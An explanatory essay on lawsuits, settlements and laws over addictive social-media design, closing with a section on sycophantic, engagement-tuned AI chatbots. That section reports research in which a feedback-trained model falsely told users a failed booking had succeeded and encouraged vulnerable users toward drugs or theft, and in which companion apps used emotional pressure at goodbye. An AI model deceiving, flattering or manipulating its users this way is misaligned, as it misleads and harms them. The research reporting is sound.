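Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching videos that praise starvation, her parents generally can't sue the platform for carrying those videos, but they can try to sue over its design. Plaintiffs argue that infinite scroll, autoplay and late-night notifications are product defects, like badly designed brakes in a car, regardless of what the feed contains. They usually add that the company knew about the danger and didn't warn anyone.

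The argument had its first big success in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour, and one of them had just opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the company could have made the filter safer without changing any messages or photos.

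An endless feed is harder to separate from the posts in it. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who handles the national group of cases, ruled on the plaintiffs' complaints feature by feature. She let them sue over weak parental controls and the lack of tools for limiting one's own time. But she ruled that Section 230 blocked their design claims over the lack of a default time limit, a nighttime block or an end to the feed. She reasoned that an optional tool leaves the company free to publish everything, while a compulsory stop would make it publish less.

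Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of the California state cases, had been more receptive a month earlier. She threw out the claims that relied only on product liability law but let plaintiffs argue that the companies had designed their features negligently. The Los Angeles jury was therefore deciding whether the companies had taken reasonable care, although people often call these "defective product" cases.

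The companies reply that any harm must come from the content, because nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank posts. They are right about the blank posts, but a feature can still add to the harm. In Schaffner and colleagues' Netflix experiment, people with autoplay switched off had the same shows available but watched less.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech gives the companies a second defense. The Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do. Ranking posts by engagement looks a lot like that kind of feed, but real feeds also apply rules against hate speech and misinformation, so a company can plausibly claim the protection.

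### The verdicts in Los Angeles and Santa Fe

K.G.M., a 20-year-old plaintiff in Los Angeles, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks, Scientific American reported. It awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The verdict is under appeal.

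The $4.2 million award against Meta equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, and the jury didn't order either company to change anything. The verdict matters because many similar cases are pending, and a thousand awards of the same size would cost Meta $4.2 billion. Meta later settled with a school district that blamed social media for its students' problems, according to Gizmodo.

Jurors in a case like this decide whether the design was a substantial cause of one person's problems. Meta's lawyers blamed K.G.M.'s difficult home life, and the jury disagreed. This verdict, like a win for Meta in the next case, would be poor evidence of whether the design is safe for the average teenager.

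A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's apps and what the company had told the public about safety, so it is only partly a verdict on engagement-maximizing design. The state also asked for limits on infinite scroll and autoplay and a cap of 90 hours a month for under-18s, according to coverage from The Verge reproduced in techyes' *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok*. The cap, equal to three hours a day, is looser than the limit Meta accepted in August, but the request about infinite scroll went further than anything in that deal.

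New Mexico's biggest win against Meta, a $25 billion judgment, came in a data-privacy case. The case did not concern feeds or autoplay, so the judgment is not part of what addictive design has cost Meta.

### What Meta agreed to in August

The trial that began in Oakland on August 18 combined the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, four of the 29 states that had sued Meta together in 2023. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had started testifying and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow when Meta settled on August 26 with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Tennessee, which had sued Meta separately in state court, joined the settlement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

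The agreement is a consent judgment, meaning a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The first five rows of the table cover the features that Fortune (2026) lists as ones the states had attacked. The other rows cover the remaining terms that relate to how long or how often teenagers use the apps. All the terms in the table apply only to under-18s in the participating states and territories.

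| Feature | What Meta agreed to | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | No term that gives the feed an end | No change |
| Autoplay | A switch that turns it off | Optional tool |
| Push notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. in the school year | Changed default |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Changed default |
| Appearance-altering filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup | Feature removed, in part |
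| Unlimited daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent agrees to more | Changed default |
| Use at night | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | Changed default |
| Long sessions | A prompt after every 15 minutes without a break, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Disclosure |
| Personalized ranking | A feed without it, for those who choose one | Optional tool |

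Most of these terms last for ten years. Parents can also make the autoplay switch and the non-personalized feed compulsory for their child, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the muting during school hours. Instagram had muted teenagers' notifications at night since 2024, but muting them during school hours is new.

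Meta's earlier reminders and TikTok's 60-minute prompt let teenagers choose to continue. Under the two-hour limit, someone else controls the override, which makes it a correction in the sense used here. Its effect depends on how many teenagers would otherwise exceed two hours. One of Meta's internal milestones for 2026 was average Instagram use of 46 minutes a day across users of all ages, so the limit probably won't affect a typical user. A teenager who spends four hours a day on the two apps will lose half of that time. The limit is sensibly designed because the people with the largest problem lose the most time.

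The limit also depends on parents, who may lift it to end an argument, and on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Meta has a year to build a system that sorts users into under-13s, teenagers and adults and meets set accuracy standards. It says it will combine time across accounts when it detects that they belong to the same teenager.

### What happens to infinite scroll

News reports disagree about whether Meta's settlement with US states addresses infinite scroll. Hughes (2026), in *US states celebrate changes to Meta's features through settlement*, wrote that teenagers would no longer be able to scroll endlessly. EMARKETER's *Meta settlement raises the bar for teen mental health safeguards* says that Meta doesn't have to turn infinite scroll off but will add a way to turn it off. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address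 infinite scroll.

The terms explain most of the disagreement. Facebook and Instagram will lock after two hours, which stops the scrolling, as Hughes describes. EMARKETER is probably referring to the autoplay switch. Meta says a teenager who uses it will have to tap or swipe to see more, but people already swipe from one Reel to the next, and there will still be another Reel after each one. The non-personalized feed changes which posts come first. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes it as free of the algorithm that tries to keep teenagers "endlessly scrolling", but a chronological feed can be just as long.

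King's description is therefore the most accurate. A teenager who changes no settings will still have an endless feed for up to two hours a day. Adults will have the same feed as before, with no time limit.

In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that plaintiffs couldn't use a design claim to demand default time limits, blocks at night or an end to the feed. The settlement she later approved includes default time limits and blocks at night. Because Meta agreed to them, she never had to decide whether a court could have imposed them on the states' behalf.

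### Money, auditors and enforcement

Meta will pay at least $12 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. (Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate $1 billion deal with Texas.) The guaranteed amount averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the $201 billion in 2025 revenue reported by Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that this was unlikely, if not impossible.

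A fine that small wouldn't by itself persuade a company to give up an engagement feature that could easily earn more, so the court's power to enforce the terms matters more than the money. An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve, will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The settlement gives parents and other private citizens no new right to sue, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

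This is still much better access than the outside researchers who tested Teen Accounts had. An auditor with usage data could find out within weeks how many parents lift the limit and whether total time falls. The public may learn little of this. JURIST reports that the auditor's findings will appear in public summaries, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

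### Paying for rules that bind rivals

About $5 billion of the money, and some of the strictest terms, depend on other companies. If TikTok and YouTube accept similar rules, the night block on Meta's apps will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and the daily limit will drop to one hour, which Platformer describes as one hour per app. If so, a teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who divides her time equally between Instagram and Facebook would still have two hours.

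Sources also differ on which companies have to agree. Meta says YouTube and TikTok must both adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks. It also says half of the contingent money depends on a matching payment from YouTube and half on one from TikTok. Bansal and Hendrix, who link to the agreement, also include Snap.

Meta argues publicly that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The evidence supports this. American teenagers turned to Instagram during TikTok's brief outage in 2025, and there is no reason to think they wouldn't move the other way. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, too, an app competing for users' time is at a disadvantage if it alone holds back on addictive design. Platformer calls the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma and objects to Meta presenting it as moral leadership. Both descriptions can be right, since a common rule would protect teenagers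 and also keep Meta from losing them to TikTok.

Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, raises a more fundamental objection in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026). She found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors. By her figures, the average attorney general's office gets about $235 million now and would get $333 million in total if the rivals joined. This gives an official deciding whether to sue TikTok, and what to demand, a reason to ask for whatever Meta's contract specifies. A legislature could bind every company at once without letting one of them help write the rule, but Congress hasn't done so.

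### TikTok in Alabama, and the states that stayed out

TikTok's settlement with Alabama followed about a month later. Alabama was about to become the first state to take TikTok to trial, according to *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), a release from the Alabama attorney general's office. The state gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with TikTok, which gives it a financial interest in persuading them to do so.

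Parts of the TikTok agreement use the same words as Meta's, but Keller considers its product commitments fairly weak by comparison. That could keep the contingent terms in Meta's deal from taking effect, because they require rivals to accept substantively equivalent obligations. If other states accept TikTok's money and its weaker terms, American teenagers may never get the one-hour limit or the longer night block.

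Few people noticed the TikTok deal, partly because Alabama filed it as an unsearchable document at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon at the end of summer.

Texas, New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the agreement with Meta. Texas made its own deal, and Florida is still in court and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts", Keller reports. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the national settlement's terms were weaker than his state's. The thousands of cases brought by individuals and school districts also continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta is trying to limit the damage from those suits and told Bansal and Hendrix that it won't work.

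### Too restrictive or too weak

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objects that the settlement will give teenagers less chance to speak, find information and form communities. It also objects that sorting users by age means collecting more personal data from everybody, including adults. Governments could then ask for that data, and the settlement doesn't stop states from using it in unrelated investigations, for example into abortions.

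Keller adds that the public had no say. Courts have struck down many state laws on children's use of social media under the First Amendment, but a private settlement can produce the same rules without First Amendment review because the company agrees to them. The teenagers whose access the settlement restricts weren't parties to the case. The state lawyers did get the judge's approval, but in Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the two sides ask her only to find the deal fair, reasonable and consistent with law and public policy. Because both sides want the deal approved, neither has much reason to argue for the users.

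Child-safety groups mostly complain that the settlement does too little. 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* argues that it relies on access restrictions and optional features instead of fixing the engagement-driven design by default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings lawsuits, thinks it leaves too much to parents. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director who had testified against Meta the week before, said it addressed very significant problems without solving them. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay was more positive because of the auditor, and argued that by asking a court to approve these protections, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate design. That seems too strong, because a company can agree to something in a settlement while maintaining that no court could have ordered it.

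The two groups of critics disagree about a lot, but a different remedy might satisfy both better than this one does. Suppose a teenager's feed stopped after 50 posts and continued only if she asked for more. She could still read and post anything she liked at any hour, so this would restrict speech much less than locking the app. It would also change the design, which is what 5Rights wants. Under the 2023 ruling, though, a plaintiff couldn't have used a design claim to demand it.

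Meta was already negotiating with the states when it introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and presented them as a voluntary step. The joint motion mentions more than two years of settlement talks, which must therefore have begun by August 2024. This makes it harder to accept Meta's description of the agreement as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", though the company may have planned Teen Accounts for other reasons too.

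### California and Australia

A 2024 California law bars companies from giving under-18s a feed that selects posts using data about their behavior, unless a parent consents. It also required companies to hide like counts from minors by default. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued before the law took effect. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the feed rule stand for the time being but blocked the rule on like counts as a violation of the First Amendment. Eleven months later California got Meta to agree to hidden like counts through the settlement, which illustrates Keller's point about private deals.

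Google, Meta and TikTok each filed new challenges to the feed rule in November 2025. The law initially covers only users whom a company actually knows to be minors. From January 2027, companies must work out users' ages. Even when fully in force, the law would allow infinite scroll, because an endless feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, complies.

Australia instead set a minimum age for holding an account and left the design as it was. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The online safety regulator said in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been duplicates or long abandoned, and the number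 doesn't show how many children stopped using the apps.

A ban doesn't fit easily on the five-step scale. A 14-year-old who leaves gets more protection from autoplay than any setting could give her, but she loses everything she liked about the app. One who stays by lying about her age gets the adult version, possibly without the protections of a teenager's account. Children can also watch YouTube without an account. When a child turns 16, she is allowed to join, and the feed will be the same one the law kept her away from. The ban also puts no pressure on companies to build a feed suitable for her.

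### The European cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws that regulators have used against infinite scroll for adults as well as children. It also produced the fastest correction. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for gift vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings within two weeks and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back to the EU.

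The company had little to lose, because the scheme was new and ran in two countries. It has more at stake in its main app. The Commission opened its wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and issued a preliminary finding in February 2026 that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations broke the law. TikTok rejected the findings as false. The Commission opened a case on Meta in May 2024 and issued preliminary findings against it in July 2026.

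A preliminary finding is not binding, and the company can read the evidence, reply and offer commitments before the Commission decides. If the Commission rules against the company, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. For Meta in 2025, the maximum would have been about $12 billion, roughly the amount it guaranteed the American states, which the states will take ten years to receive in full. The Commission rarely imposes the maximum fine, but it can also require changes to the service. It has suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll and enforce effective breaks. No American court or settlement has required either change for adults.

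### How much the whistleblowers contributed

The states' case can be traced fairly directly to Frances Haugen. Ortutay and Chan report that the investigation behind it followed newspaper articles, first in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, about what the company knew of Instagram's effects on teenagers. Those articles were based on Haugen's documents. The attorneys general could then use their legal powers to demand many more. At trial, they presented the documents and called former employees such as Béjar.

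The states might well have sued Meta without Frances Haugen, since many of them were already pressing the company over Instagram Kids before the articles based on her leaked documents appeared. She probably made their investigation start sooner and told them what to look for. But she didn't embarrass Meta into much more than optional tools before the states sued.

Public anger also contributed in ways that are harder to measure. Jurors read the news, attorneys general have to win elections, and bipartisan agreement on this scale is unusual in American politics. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom thought Meta wouldn't have settled unless it felt "really exposed", according to Stanford Law School's *Meta to Pay Up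 to $17.1 Billion in Landmark Settlement*. These explanations all involve a threat from a court or a legislature, and nobody seems to have suggested that Meta settled because it was losing users.

### From design to remedy

| Design | In use since | Legal remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's points for watching | April 2024 | Withdrawn from the EU for good in August 2024 | 4 months |
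| Instagram's public like counts | 2010 | Hidden by default for most American teenagers, agreed in August 2026 | 16 years |
| Instagram at any hour of the night | 2010 | Blocked by default for the same teenagers, agreed in August 2026 | 16 years |
| Infinite scroll | 2006 | None of the verdicts, settlements or laws above gives the feed an end | 20 years so far |

Some of this delay is reasonable. Nobody could have known in 2006 what infinite scroll would do on a phone, because the iPhone didn't exist yet, and a court needs evidence of harm before it can act. A fairer starting point is September 2021, when the public learned from the Journal's articles what Meta's own research had found. The attorneys general announced their investigation that November, filed suit in October 2023 and reached trial in August 2026. The settlement came almost five years after the articles, and more than half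 of that time passed between the complaint and the trial.

The contrast with TikTok Lite suggests that timing matters a lot. European regulators acted before the rewards had become a habit for millions of people or a large source of income, and they could threaten to suspend the feature while they investigated. The American states had to prove their case against a finished product that earned billions, and the feature kept running throughout. A girl who had just turned 13 when the Journal's articles came out was, by the time Meta settled, a month short of 18, the age at which the settlement's protections end.

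## How far the precedent applies to AI that pleases its users

A company can tune a chatbot to raise measured use, even though chatbots have no feeds or reels. User-pleasing AI means an AI system trained or tuned on users' approval or continued use, which pushes it toward flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and toward fostering attachment. Feeds and slot machines are a useful precedent only if people are drawn to such systems even when the systems harm them.

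### Whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the writer of every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, then the best-known model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. One version had instructions to treat the user's behavior as justified, and the other as unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The published study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*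 (*Science*, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

The comparison version condemned the user, so part of the gap may come from people disliking condemnation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral AI that laid out several perspectives without taking sides. In the three-week study of 1,364 Americans, people who talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral one. The difference was small, and the people who talked to the flattering AI spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended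 to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would end up further apart, as they should have if they had taken the AI's arguments at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the AI's facts and counterarguments and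 discounted its flattery.

A more flattering version removed most of this benefit, and people rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This may conflict less with Ibrahim and colleagues' results than it seems to, because people want the right answer when they are deciding how to invest but may want someone to take their side after an argument with a sister.

The default AI was also already fairly flattering. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most flattering version. People who discussed policy or got help writing emails found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying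 than the default, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the default.

So companies may already supply about as much flattery as users like. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, but every model favored the side the user leaned toward. Competition may be keeping the flattery from getting worse without helping to remove it.

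### Training on approval

A company can produce a flattering model without meaning to, by training it to give answers that earn better ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small Meta model, using software to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error from the booking system. Users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

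In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some simulated users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to take drugs or commit theft. The model learned to give those users such encouragement even when they were only 2% of the total, and it behaved properly with everyone else.

The simulated users came with background notes that contained hints about who was gullible, so the experiment can't show that real chatbots do this. But it does show that tests could easily miss the behavior. If an auditor tried the model on 50 users picked at random, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

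In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users found it absurdly flattering. The company said that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Ratings can also mislead because they come too early. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how strongly its replies invited friendship. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people felt sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The four weeks of conversations had no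 discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

A company that trains on first impressions will therefore tend to make its AI friendlier than people would choose after a month. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. But very friendly versions put people off, which may limit how friendly companies make their AI.

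### Loneliness and long goodbyes

In one of the larger studies of chatbots and loneliness, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who used it for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

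The researchers did randomize which version of the chatbot people used, and the results show that a more engaging design isn't always more harmful. People given an expressive, engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for people who typed, but at the same amount of daily use they were less dependent on it.

The question is sharper for companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found in experiments that talking to a companion made people less lonely, at least in the short term. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship was correlated with lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with other people, but the correlation doesn't establish cause, and most of the original users didn't reply.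 Of those who did, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many people do manage to leave.

Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. In five of them, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" The share ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies or whether their models learned them from romantic fiction and role-play.

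Either way, the pressure makes people stay longer. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary goodbye and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". They stayed for that message out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues then showed these replies to another group and asked whether they would consider quitting the app. The average answer out of 100 was 46 for the ordinary goodbye, 70 for a needy message ("I exist solely for you, remember?") and 43 for the "one more thing" message. Customers would therefore punish clumsy manipulation, but not the kind that kept people longest.

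### Who pays, and what leaving costs

AI that pleases its users could therefore repeat the pattern of social media, at least in personal conversations. Whether markets would correct the problem depends on how AI products differ from a social media feed.

| | Social feeds | AI assistants | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Ads | Subscriptions and business customers, with ads growing | Subscriptions and extras, with ads on some |
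| Cost of one more hour of use | Very small | Noticeable, since each reply takes computing power | Noticeable |
| What a user loses by leaving | Friends and followers | Saved chats and a familiar manner | The companion |
| Customers who lose money when the product is wrong | Few | Many | Few |
| Testing by outsiders | Hard without the company's help | Fairly easy for the basic model | Possible with test accounts |

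Subscriptions should weaken the incentive to maximize engagement, as Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts, especially since an AI company loses money on subscribers who use it very heavily. But subscribers who feel attached are less likely to cancel. Replika sells subscriptions, yet 31% of its replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative.

Assistants are also gaining a second source of income, advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to users on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheap Go plan. By the end of August the ads were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion,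 so ads bring in roughly a dollar a year per user. Meta's total revenue in 2025 was about 200 times OpenAI's $1 billion from ads. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads, while Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads for Facebook and Instagram.

Ads in a chatbot may not reward long sessions as much as ads in a feed do. A person who asks which dishwasher to buy is worth a lot to an advertiser even if she leaves after two minutes. Gupta (2026), in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, reports that ChatGPT also keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. An evening-long conversation about depression therefore earns OpenAI no ad revenue, though it still costs money to run. But these are company policies, which OpenAI can change. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, points out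 that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and objectives, and that Google and Facebook also started with small, harmless-looking ads.

The biggest difference from social media is probably that users' friends aren't on the service. People can switch chatbots without being left out, so the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured on campuses shouldn't exist here. Leaving an AI companion is harder because the user can't take it with her.

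Business customers also give AI companies a reason to prefer accuracy. A firm that uses a model to write software finds out when the code fails, regardless of how the model presented it. Companies often sell the same model to the public, so everyone could benefit. But Naveed and Fain's accurate and flattering versions were the same model with different instructions, so a company could easily sell a blunt version to law firms and a flattering one to lonely people.

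Outsiders can at least test how chatbots respond to users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to each of those 102 models, which nobody could do with Instagram's feed. Such tests usually start from an empty conversation, so they reveal less about how a chatbot treats a user it has months of notes on.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to users.

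This was voice in Hirschman's sense, and it worked about as fast as the revolt against loot boxes. But the customers were demanding the more pleasing product. Not all of them wanted flattery, since some had built their work around GPT-4o or preferred its writing. Replika faced a similar backlash in 2023 after it removed erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues note that users responded with something like grief. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month.

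A company that wants to make its AI less flattering may therefore have to resist its most vocal customers. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. No law required this, though by then OpenAI faced several lawsuits over GPT-4o's conversations with people who later killed themselves.

### Better than feeds, or the same again

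There is a good case that competition is more likely to correct flattery in AI assistants than it was to correct the endless feed. People pay for assistants because they want correct answers, they can switch to a rival in a minute, and they don't seem to want more flattery than they already get. Researchers also noticed the problem early and can measure it from outside the companies. None of these conditions held for the endless feed.

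The pessimist can reply that feeds also looked harmless at this stage, and that Instagram's feed changed once the company had investors to satisfy and TikTok to compete with. Users can easily switch to a rival, but most may choose whichever chatbot makes them feel understood. Flattery is also harder to notice than autoplay. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering AI as objective and fair about as often as the non-flattering one. People who don't know they are getting biased advice have no reason to leave or complain.

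Markets and public backlash will probably correct AI that pleases its users at work and on most factual questions, where people discover mistakes and somebody suffers the consequences. They seem more likely to fail than succeed with AI companions and personal advice. If an AI wrongly assures a woman that she was right to stop speaking to her brother, she may never discover the mistake.

### Lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws

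Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The change to chats was a correction only for minors, and it followed a lawsuit rather than a loss of customers.

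Chatbot companies may find it harder than social media companies to use Section 230 as a defense, because their own software writes the words. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August.

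Legislators have moved much faster on companion chatbots than they did on social media feeds. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that 12 states had passed laws on these chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users that they are talking to an AI and having a plan for users in crisis. The first is only disclosure on the five-step scale, and the second does not address flattery.

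Two newer laws go further. California's, signed in September, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). New York's, signed on October 28, takes effect in January 2027 and bans 12 kinds of chatbot behavior with under-18s. The list includes "flattery or sycophancy" and simulated emotional relationships, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The state's attorney general can sue, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

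Both laws could also affect adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies in California must either work out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that every user in New York gets the child's version until the company establishes that she is an adult. If many adults skip the age check, New York will have changed the default for them too, but adults who complete the check will have personal data collected.

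New York's ban on flattery will be hard to enforce because flattery is a matter of degree. Autoplay is either on or off, but praise for a nervous child's first essay may be flattery or good teaching. Regulators could borrow a method from Cheng and colleagues, who compared how often models and human advisers endorsed people's actions. A chatbot that sides with the user in half the disputes where everyone else blames him would count as flattering under almost any definition.
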